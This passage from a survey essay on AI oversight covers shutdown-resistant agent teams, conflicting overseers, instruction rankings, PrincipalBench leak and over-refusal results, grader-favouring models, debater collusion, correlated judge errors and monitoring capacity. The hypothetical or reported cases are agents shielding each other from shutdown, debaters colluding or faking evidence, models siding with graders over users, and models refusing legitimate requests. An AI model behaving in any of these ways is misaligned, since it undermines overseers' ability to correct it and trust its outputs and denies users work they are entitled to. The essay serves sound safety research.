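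*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a different solution, an agent that has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, it prefers earning 10 coins to earning 5 if it will shut down on Tuesday either way, but it has no preference between earning 5 coins before a Tuesday shutdown and earning 50 before a Friday shutdown. Under some further conditions, such an agent will never give up anything to change the probability of running for one length of time instead of another. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) develops a reward function for training agents to behave this way. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance, and that such an agent may plan as though it were certain to survive a shutdown command even when its chance of surviving is tiny.

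The condition concerns only how long the agent itself runs, so agents in a group can satisfy it and still protect each other from shutdown. Suppose agents A and B work together, and A will run until Friday whatever happens. A may still prefer that B also run until Friday rather than stop on Tuesday, because B helps it earn more coins. Both futures are the same length for A, so the condition allows this preference and allows A to pay to prevent B's shutdown. B may do the same for A, so together they could resist both shutdowns even though neither would resist its own.

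A natural repair would be to let an agent prefer one future to another only if every agent runs for the same length of time in both. That would remove A's reason to protect B's switch. It could also remove A's reason to restart B after an accidental crash, even though the people running the team would usually want A to do so.

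## Whose correction counts when several overseers disagree?

All of these designs assume that the overseers agree. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its drug orders. The head pharmacist tells it to stop an order because the dose looks wrong. A senior doctor with equal authority tells it to continue because a patient needs the drug today. If accepting correction means doing what each overseer orders, the agent can't accept correction here, because it has to disobey one of them. The criteria of Soares and colleagues don't resolve this conflict either. They require the agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, but if the doctor can cancel the pharmacist's stop, the pharmacist has lost that ability.

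Always letting "stop" win is not enough to resolve disagreements between overseers, because stopping can do harm and not every correction is a stop. The patient may suffer without the drug, and one overseer may want to retrain the agent to be more cautious while another wants it less cautious. The single-overseer definition of corrigibility therefore extends to several overseers only if somebody adds a rule for deciding between them.

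### Can a team be a principal?

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants developers to train an AI system with corrigibility as its only goal. He told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that other goals, even good ones, give a system reasons to resist correction. He also called the plan extremely dangerous and said that hardly anyone had tested it. In his writing on the proposal, he leaves open whether a team of people can be a principal at all. This question is especially awkward for his design, because an agent with no views about how the world should be can't use them to choose between overseers who disagree.

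Harms also asks why a person's order today should override the same person's order yesterday. Suppose a manager tells an agent on Monday to publish a sales report every Friday, then on Thursday tells it to hold that week's report. The agent should hold it, but Monday's order still applies to the following week's report. The agent can't ignore past orders, since every order is in the past by the time the agent acts on it. Even one person is in effect a series of overseers, and the natural rule is that a later order replaces an earlier one where they conflict.

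One exception is a manager who says on Monday, "Don't let me send angry emails on Friday, whatever I tell you then." The rule usually works because the manager has authority over both orders, remembers the first when giving the second, and can explain if the agent asks.

In a team, no member has that authority over the others' orders. Suppose five editors share an agent. Four tell it to publish an article, and then the fifth tells it not to. Under the latest-order rule, the agent doesn't publish, but it would have if the fifth editor had spoken first. Any editor who wants to win therefore has a reason to wait or to keep repeating the order. If the five orders are votes on one decision, their sequence shouldn't matter, and the agent should publish by four votes to one. To do that, it needs rules for which orders belong to the same decision, when voting closes and how to count the votes.

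A team can plausibly be a principal if it has a procedure for turning its members' opinions into a single instruction. It matters who runs that procedure. A board that votes and then instructs the agent has settled the conflict before the agent hears about it. This was Christiano's answer to the problem of many principals. An agent that collects the opinions itself can influence the result by choosing whom to ask first and how to describe the options. If it needs only one approval and can choose whom to ask, it can pick its own overseer.

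### Vetoes and majorities

Some disagreements occur because one side is mistaken, and we can compare rules for settling them by their error rates. Suppose three overseers check each action an agent proposes. Each misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

If any one of them can stop the agent, a harmful action gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But a harmless action goes ahead only when all three allow it, so together they block 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of harmless actions. The last two columns below show the expected results for 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful.

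| Rule | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions that pass, per 1,000 actions | Harmless actions blocked, per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 99 |
| Any one of three can stop | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.1 | 268 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 1.0 | 28 |
| All three must agree to stop | 48.8% | 0.1% | 4.9 | 1 |

Majority rule lets through fewer harmful actions than a single overseer does and blocks fewer harmless ones. Giving each overseer a veto prevents about one more harm per 1,000 actions than majority rule, but blocks about 240 more harmless actions. The veto is worth having only if letting a harmful action through is at least 250 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may be true of deleting a hospital's records, but probably not of sending a clumsy email.

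The choice of rule can also affect whether the agent asks for approval at all. In the off-switch game, an agent waits for approval only if it expects a better result from waiting. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 3 and a 20% chance of being worth −1, so acting without approval is worth 2.2 on average. Waiting is worth 2.31 under majority rule, 2.12 with one overseer, and 1.75 if any of the three can stop the action, so the agent waits only under majority rule. The veto rule looks the most cautious, but it gives the agent the strongest reason to bypass its overseers. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead, waiting would be worth 1.59 under the veto rule and 0.25 under majority rule, and acting without approval would be much worse than either.

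Overseers also need a rule for restarting. If anyone can stop the agent and anyone can restart it, the last person to act decides whether it runs, as with the five editors. As a compromise, any overseer could pause an action, and the majority could decide whether it stays blocked. If nobody changes their mind, 24.3% of harmless actions go ahead after a delay and only 2.8% stay blocked. However, 9.6% of harmful actions also go ahead after a delay, because only one overseer spotted the problem. The pause is useful if it gives that overseer time to convince one of the others.

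As with Condorcet's juries, the differences between the rules shrink if the overseers tend to make the same mistakes. The figures also assume that everyone would agree on what is harmful if they had the facts. If three people each object to 10% of actions, independently and for good reasons of their own, giving each a veto will block 27.1% of actions, and each can demand concessions for letting the rest through. Majority rule avoids the deadlock, but it lets two of the three overrule the third every time.

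### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic handle most conflicts by ranking the people who give instructions. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It rewrote the document in October 2026 because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the ranking: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

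The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, sets out the levels in full, with the highest authority first:

| Level | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only; nobody can override these rules in a conversation |
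| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds to a conversation |
| Developer | Customers who build products on the model |
| User | People who use those products |
| Guideline | Defaults that users or developers can override without saying so explicitly |
| No authority | Quoted text, web pages and the output of other programs |

If a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, the chatbot should decline to help a customer with a tax return, because the shop is the developer. If the shop has given no instructions about style, the customer can ask for answers in the voice of a pirate. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors.

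Within a level of authority, a later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, which is the rule for one person who changes their mind. If the five editors share a chat as ordinary users, their messages all have the same authority, so the most recent one takes precedence when they conflict. When two root rules conflict, under the 2025 version the model should default to inaction, so either rule can in effect block an action.

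The ranking leaves a lot to the model's judgement. The model has to decide whether an instruction conflicts with the intent behind a higher one, whether a new message replaces an old one or adds to it, and whether an instruction looks like a mistake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes rubrics for such cases. To limit side effects, for example, the model should weigh whether an action is reversible and proportionate against how quickly it completes the task. In the October 2026 text that Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked but shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself.

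The new version also has a section that tells models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that somebody has compromised that oversight. Another addition forbids models to get around a restriction by delegating, which rules out handing a forbidden task to another agent whose overseer is more lenient.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which *Claude's new constitution* announced in January 2026. In the January text of *Claude's Constitution*, the principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users. Claude gives them trust in roughly that order. The order isn't strict, since users keep some protections that operators can't remove. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. When principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making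 processes have the final say.

The constitution also covers conversations with several users. An operator can give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its budget, as in an ordinary company. Dividing authority by subject would prevent many conflicts between the editors, but they could still disagree about a design that costs too much.

### Loyalty when the other side is talking

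An agent can apply a ranking only if it keeps track of who is speaking and what they are entitled to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested this with PrincipalBench, 75 scenarios in which an agent works for one person while talking to another. Li works at Pine AI, whose agent handles phone disputes on customers' behalf.

In one example, the agent sells a used car. The owner is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but doesn't want the buyer to know her minimum or how keen she is to sell. Another language model plays the buyer, who may probe, flatter, apply pressure or invent deadlines. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to an ultimatum, hints that the owner is keen, or writes a listing that contains the secret. Other scenarios test whether it protects third parties, such as witnesses to an incident. The agent also fails if it refuses the owner's reasonable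 requests, so refusing everything gets a bad score.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 core scenarios with three sets of instructions, making 108 runs per model, and repeated the whole test five times. A program searched the conversations for the secret facts, and two language models judged whether the agent had failed. The models fell into two main groups, with GLM-4.6 in between at a 46% failure rate.

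| Group | Range of failure rates | Runs with an unjustified refusal | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine selective models | 5.5–19.5% | 14% | 12% |
| Three over-refusing models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Qwen3.5-27B) | 53.6–75.3% | 67% | 3% |

If models were tested only for leaks, the over-refusing ones would look safest. The gap between the two groups widened on 24 new scenarios, where the over-refusing models refused wrongly in 82% of runs and leaked in 1%, while the selective models refused wrongly in 9% and leaked in 18%.

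Li and Shi then tried to improve the results with a seven-rule prompt. One rule was to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify. Another was to decline without naming the secret, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is one. In one set of runs, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12% with the prompt, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 44% to 76%.

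The prompt also made agents suspicious of their own principals. In 9 of 12 extra tests, the agent refused a legitimate request from its principal, such as help drafting the principal's own self-review. Labeling each message with its author reduced the refusals to 3 of 12. This result is useful for anyone designing a ranking, because the agent had the right rule but applied it to the wrong person. The same confusion can arise under the Model Spec. The 2025 version lets developers put any data in user messages, so a developer who passes on a buyer's words that way may give the buyer a user's authority.

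Training small models to imitate a larger one that had the prompt reduced failures, at least according to the main judge. But no version had low rates of both leaks and unjustified refusals, even with reinforcement learning, different rewards or more training data. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the split between models, since the training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly the same 36 scenarios. A better method might still reduce both kinds of failure. The nine selective models already do fairly well on both, so developers don't have to choose between an agent that tells everything and one that refuses everything.

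Li and Shi also cite a related trade-off in a commercial model. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, and found that the training contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam.

PrincipalBench is easier than the hospital case in that only one of the two people has authority over the agent. It is also artificial, since people may apply pressure in ways that a scripted language model doesn't. The 13 models tested are older than the current frontier models.

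### The grader as an unlisted overseer

Published rankings leave out whatever grades a model during training, though this grader strongly influences the model. The grader usually rewards much the same behaviour that users want, so a model's behaviour doesn't reveal which of them it is trying to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

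The result comes from a single run of one model without safety training, so it doesn't show how often released models favour a grader over a user. It does show that reinforcement learning can push a model towards a ranking of overseers that nobody wrote down. A developer who then adds a chain of command to the model's instructions has to overcome that tendency. If the model follows the chain of command only because graders reward it for doing so, it may stop when it believes that a grader wants something else.

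### What a fixed ranking restores

Suppose overseers have ranks from 1 to n, and the agent follows the highest-ranked one who has given an order on a question. The agent then has only one order to follow at any time. Results for a single overseer can apply to that order if no two overseers share a rank, the agent can tell who is speaking, and the agent doesn't influence who speaks. The five editors violate the first condition, and the agents that mistook their own principals for strangers violated the second.

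Suppose a user approves an action that the developer would forbid if asked. If the agent wants to take that action and only has to obey orders already given, it has a reason to keep the developer uninformed. To prevent this, developers would have to extend the ban on manipulation in the Soares criteria to overseers who haven't yet given instructions, and perhaps require the agent to tell those overseers about decisions they would want to make.

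An advantage of fixed rankings over votes is that they give nobody a reason to misreport what they want, because one person's choice decides, an exception that Gibbard's theorem allows. But the agent ignores what the other overseers know. If the three overseers from the earlier example have a fixed order and the first reviews everything, the error rates are those of a single overseer, without the improvement that majority rule would bring.

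A ranking of overseers also determines whom the agent obeys, but it does not resolve their disagreement. A pharmacist overruled by the doctor still thinks the dose is wrong, and a user overruled by the developer may never see the developer's instructions. Critch's objection to treating a company as a single principal applies too, because people outside the chain of command can still fight over what the agent does.

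The most serious weakness is that anyone who steals the highest-ranked overseer's credentials gains control of the agent. Letting lower-ranked overseers pause the agent would help, provided the thief can't cancel the pause. Anthropic's constitution has a different safeguard. Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that somebody has compromised its normal chain of authority, for example by stealing the model. But Claude must then judge for itself whether its overseers have lost their authority, and if it wrongly decides that they have, it will refuse a legitimate correction.

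## Does scalable oversight survive collusion and shared errors?

A chain of command settles whose judgement counts, but that judgement can still be wrong. Scalable oversight uses AI helpers to improve it, which creates two problems that don't arise with a single agent. The helpers may share an interest in misleading the overseer, or all make the same honest mistake.

### Debate

Debate begins with a question that the judge can't answer reliably alone. Two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who won. Developers train the agents to win, usually by having one model play both sides. After training, they can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, because the model should have learned not to give answers that it can't defend.

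In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday, one agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check one fact about passports instead of comparing every possible destination. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in board games with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

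Debate assumes that the debaters' payoffs are strictly opposed, that one judge decides, and that neither debater has a stake in anything outside the game. The single judge is the easiest assumption to drop. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, in case individuals cling to false beliefs. The debaters' interests remain opposed, since one still wins only if the other loses. But the panel beats a single judge only under conditions like those of Condorcet's jury theorem. If its members want different things, the debaters will learn to argue for whatever most of them want.

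### Why strictly opposed debaters can't both gain by colluding

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Two evenly matched debaters could agree to take turns letting each other's false answers through, but each would then average 0, the same as in honest debate. Neither gains from the deal, and whoever is due to lose a round can win it by refuting the false answer.

Debaters can't enforce a deal to collude by threatening to retaliate in later debates. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Each player can also guarantee that value, whatever the other does. The value is 0 for evenly matched debaters, so one who breaks the deal gains in that debate, and the other can't push her average payoff below 0 afterwards. Debaters who remember past debates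 therefore have no reason to play differently. A shared signal for coordinating their moves doesn't help them collude either, since *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) points out that the correlated equilibria of a zero-sum game are all Nash equilibria.

The argument that zero-sum payoffs prevent collusion works only with two sides. If three evenly matched debaters compete for a prize worth 6, each expects 2. Two of them can work together, take 3 each and leave the third with nothing, even though the payoffs still add up to 6. In their version with many agents, Irving and colleagues avoid this by pairing the agents, so that each pair plays its own zero-sum game.

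### When the debaters share a stake in the answer

Now suppose both debaters also gain 0.2 whenever the judge accepts a false answer, perhaps because both want the judge to approve the same project. In a one-off debate, the agent due to lose would still expose the lie, since winning is worth 1 and staying quiet is worth −0.8. Over many debates, taking turns winning with false answers gives each an average of 0.2 per debate, compared with 0 for honest debate. If they value each debate at 90% of the one before, keeping the deal is worth about 1.47 to the agent who loses today. Breaking it is worth 1 today and nothing after that, because the two go back to honest debate. Retaliation is now a real threat because it would end the gains both get from the deal.

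Honest debate is still an equilibrium in this example, so a shared stake makes collusion possible but not certain. If developers grade each debate separately, training gives the agents no direct reason to care about later debates or about what the judge believes. But if training accidentally makes a model care about these things, both debaters probably will, because they are copies. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched, but it also gives them more similar interests than two unrelated models would have. Isolating them may not help much, since copies can behave alike without communicating. Isolation can also fail, as it did for agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

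Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This helps only if the debater that discovers a lie exposes it.

Designers can also choose to remove the opposition between debaters. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but nobody has an independent test of honesty, so the pair could earn the reward by agreeing on consistent falsehoods. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) nevertheless argues for cooperation. Its examples of competitive debate include debaters who faked evidence, overstated their confidence and repeated each other's arguments. It proposes that both debaters try to reduce uncertainty about the right answer and point out missing evidence on either side. This design is better for agents that have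 that aim, but debate was meant for cases where the developer doesn't know whether they do.

Even a tiny shared interest among debaters can matter. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses debaters who answer a question one after another, each seeing the earlier answers, and then argue before a judge. Of the two possible answers, the true one is slightly easier to support. Each debater mainly wants the judge to pick its answer, and splits the credit with anyone who gave the same one. Each also very slightly prefers that the judge be wrong.

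All debaters tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. Two debaters are honest because a liar would lose a one-against-one debate to a truth-teller. With three, the side with more debaters wins. If the first two disagree, the third can win with either answer, so it follows its slight preference for lying. The second foresees this and lies as well, because two successful liars split the credit two ways, while three truth-tellers would split it three ways. The first then lies too, to avoid ending up alone.

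This odd-even rule depends on an artificial judge who adds up evidence without considering who selected it, so it is no guide to how many debaters to use. More generally, when debaters would do equally well with either answer, a very weak shared preference can determine which one they give.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can pursue an outside aim while still winning honestly, so such an aim does not always produce a wrong verdict.

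### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can sometimes win without any collusion, because the honest one can't find the flaw. In recursive debate, one agent splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and the two repeat this until they reach something the judge can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether a factor exists, but neither can find it. With three rounds of ten subclaims each, an opponent who challenges at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

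Their solution gives the two agents different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. Alice scores points if Bob's new estimates disagree with his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they disagree in the other direction.
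5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose one of the ten subclaims in Alice's argument is false and nobody knows which. Bob can reject the argument without finding the flaw by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

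Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward without using too much more computation than she does. They also prove that an honest prover can win if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. An argument that most studies of a drug found a benefit is fairly stable if two thirds of them did. A proof with 100 essential steps is unstable because a 1% chance of error at each step could make an error somewhere nearly certain. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

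A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the definition of stability after an error was found in the main theorem. The proof limits how finely Alice can divide her argument. The bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the guarantee is practical only when each round has few subclaims.

Like those for ordinary debate, these guarantees assume that Alice's payoff is always the reverse of Bob's, that neither has a stake outside the game, and that human judgement in the last round counts as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors as an open problem. The main difference from ordinary debate is the type of equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. The theorem proves that Bob has a way to beat a dishonest Alice, but he has no reason to use it if he wants her lie to succeed. Developers are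 supposed to judge whether training worked from Alice's average score, but a high score is good evidence only if Bob was trying to beat her.

### Amplification

In amplification, a person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, an AI model answers those, and the person combines the results. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. To save the person's time, developers can also train models to imitate the splitting and combining. None of these steps involves an opponent.

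The method assumes that the helpers try to answer correctly and that whoever asks the subquestions can expose a bad answer. The helpers are usually copies of one model, with the same blind spots.

Suppose a planner asks ten helpers to each estimate the cost of a different section of a new railway, and every estimate is wrong by £10 million. If the errors are randomly high or low, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about £32 million. If all ten helpers use the same outdated steel price and guess too low, the total is £100 million too low. The planner may add the figures correctly and be reassured by their consistency. The wrong total then becomes training data for the next model, which may repeat the error when it answers questions that depend on the railway's cost.

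Asking more helpers doesn't solve this. Suppose a conclusion is right only if all nine of its subanswers are right, and a helper answers each subquestion correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Helpers per subquestion, majority decides | Chance the conclusion is right if helpers err independently | Chance if all helpers on a subquestion make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
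| 3 | 94% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 63% |

Irving and colleagues suggest training the subquestion-asking model to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which makes amplification more like debate. This would catch contradictions between helpers, but not the steel price, because all the helpers agree on it.

### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training tests whether people could train systems more capable than themselves. Researchers first train a small model on a task using correct answers. This weak supervisor then labels new examples, and a larger model trains on its labels. Researchers hope the larger model will draw on what it already knows and do better than its supervisor, instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes.

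For this to work, the supervisor must label as well as it can, and its errors mustn't form a pattern that the student will learn. The method also assumes that the student isn't deliberately hiding what it knows.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' average score from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%. Training on correct answers instead raised it to 86.3%, so the weak labels produced about two thirds of that improvement.

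The students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from things the supervisor knew and the student didn't, whereas the supervisor's labels confirm any false belief the two share.

### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

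Two accurate judges often agree because both are right, so a measure of their similarity has to allow for this. Suppose two judges each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

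Nine language models judged whether other models' answers to difficult exam questions were correct, without seeing the official answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

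This favouritism is a serious problem when one model grades another's work. It should matter less in a debate between two copies of the same model, since the judge has no reason to favour one over the other. The greater danger in debate is that the judge and both debaters share a false belief, because nobody will challenge it.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, even between models from different developers, but they did not establish why. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

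More recent results are similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier models were more accurate than open-weight ones on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, but shared more of their remaining errors. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Using judges from several companies therefore added almost no independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

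Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. Under a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.42, six judges are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.4.

A developer could combine frontier and open-weight judges, which shared fewer errors with each other than with judges of their own kind. But this adds less accurate judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the most independent panel did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

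Another approach is to check the panel's warnings against outcomes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines the warnings of several weaker overseers and adjusts how cautiously a stronger agent must behave as violations occur. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% in a programming test and 10.9% in a set of text-based games. Its guarantee holds without assumptions about how the data are distributed, so shared errors don't invalidate it. The method needs feedback after each step on whether a violation occurred. It tolerates some noise and delay in that feedback, but on the hardest tasks, violations may not be discovered until much later.

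### What happens as the capability gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the models on the Elo scale, on which a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% of the available points. They used the results to predict what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still, until the chain covered a gap of 400 points in general ability.

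| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) correctly says that debate had the highest success rate in these results. But at this gap, debate was hardly better than having the judge pick a side at random, which gives the right answer 50% of the time. Random players almost never win the other games.

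The predictions come from multiplying the chances of success at each step, so three steps with a 90% chance each would give 73%. This assumes the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between them could raise or lower the overall chance of success. They also extrapolated from older models playing fairly simple games, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

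The results for a single debate were more encouraging. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. But the debaters were told to oppose each other and did so. Engels and colleagues note that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge, but did not study that possibility.

Other experiments suggest that debate can help, depending on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% afterwards. Weaker AI judges did not correct themselves in the same way, which is a problem for developers who want to replace expensive human judges with AI. The study also reports that the benefit carried over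 to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data provide no statistical support for this claim.

Debate also compares well with consultancy, in which a judge questions one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors in the human version happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which an opposing debater has a reason to bring up.

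Few of these experiments test for shared errors, and some designs exclude them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two expert models work together to find the truth. It uses only questions on which the experts initially disagreed. That is sensible for studying how to resolve disagreements, but it excludes every question on which both experts began with the same wrong answer, where an overseer most needs help.

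### One overseer and 50 agents

Even a perfect judge has limited time. Suppose one person can review 100 actions a day and oversees 50 agents that each take 40. The person sees 5% of the 2,000 actions. If two of those actions are harmful, a random sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one. Some harms also depend on two actions together, as when one agent orders stock for a warehouse that another agent is closing. The chance that a random sample includes both is only 0.25%. With 500 agents, the person would see 0.5% of all actions.

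*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Its term *oversight capacity* includes both the expertise to understand the work and the staff and tools to control it. More agents increase the need for oversight, but AI tools can increase capacity. For example, an AI monitor could examine all 2,000 actions and pass the 100 most suspicious to the person. If those 100 include 80% of the harmful actions, the person sees that 80% while still reading only 5% of the total.

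A model that doesn't recognise an action as harmful may both take it as an agent and approve it as a monitor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which considers who should be legally accountable for AI agents, warns that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem doesn't by itself prevent it. It says human control is most strained when one or a few people are responsible for many agents.

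The agents could also decide when to call on the person. *The Oversight Game* models this with one agent and one human. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees in the same step. Asking and overseeing both carry a penalty, so doing either all the time is wasteful.

The main theorem shows that if the agent does better by acting alone than by asking in some situation, the human does no worse, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must be a *potential game*, in which a single function tracks how much each player gains or loses by changing strategy. Second, the human must get no separate benefit from the agent asking more often. Developers can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing.

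In a test on simulated office and household tasks, one language model learned to act as the agent and another learned to act as the human overseer. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer stepped in 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

If 50 agents behaved like this one and 1% of their combined 2,000 daily actions were risky, they would send the person about 97 requests a day, just within the limit of 100. Reviewing 5% of actions could then cover almost all the risky ones. But in one training run, the agent asked at 19.3% of safe steps, which would mean about 400 requests a day. The person would then have to leave most requests unanswered, including some about risky actions unless there was a good way to sort them.

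The original game has no such limit, because one agent's question never delays another's. With 50 agents, each unnecessary question takes time that another agent may need. A similar theorem for many agents and one busy overseer seems plausible, because potential games can have more than two players and include models of traffic congestion. *The Oversight Game* leaves such a theorem to future work. The theorem would still have to assume that every agent's incentives match the human's closely enough, so it wouldn't cover agents with a shared interest in not asking.

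## Do models stay aligned when they work in groups or as copies?

A person who can check only a small share of the work relies on failures being rare and scattered. Copies of one model may not fail that way, because whatever makes one copy fail can make the others fail too.

### Scattered failures and simultaneous ones

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one that week is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance of ten or more is only about one in nine million, and in practice all 1,000 will never fail together. If the failures are perfectly correlated, there is a 99.9% chance that no instance fails that week and a 0.1% chance that all of them do.

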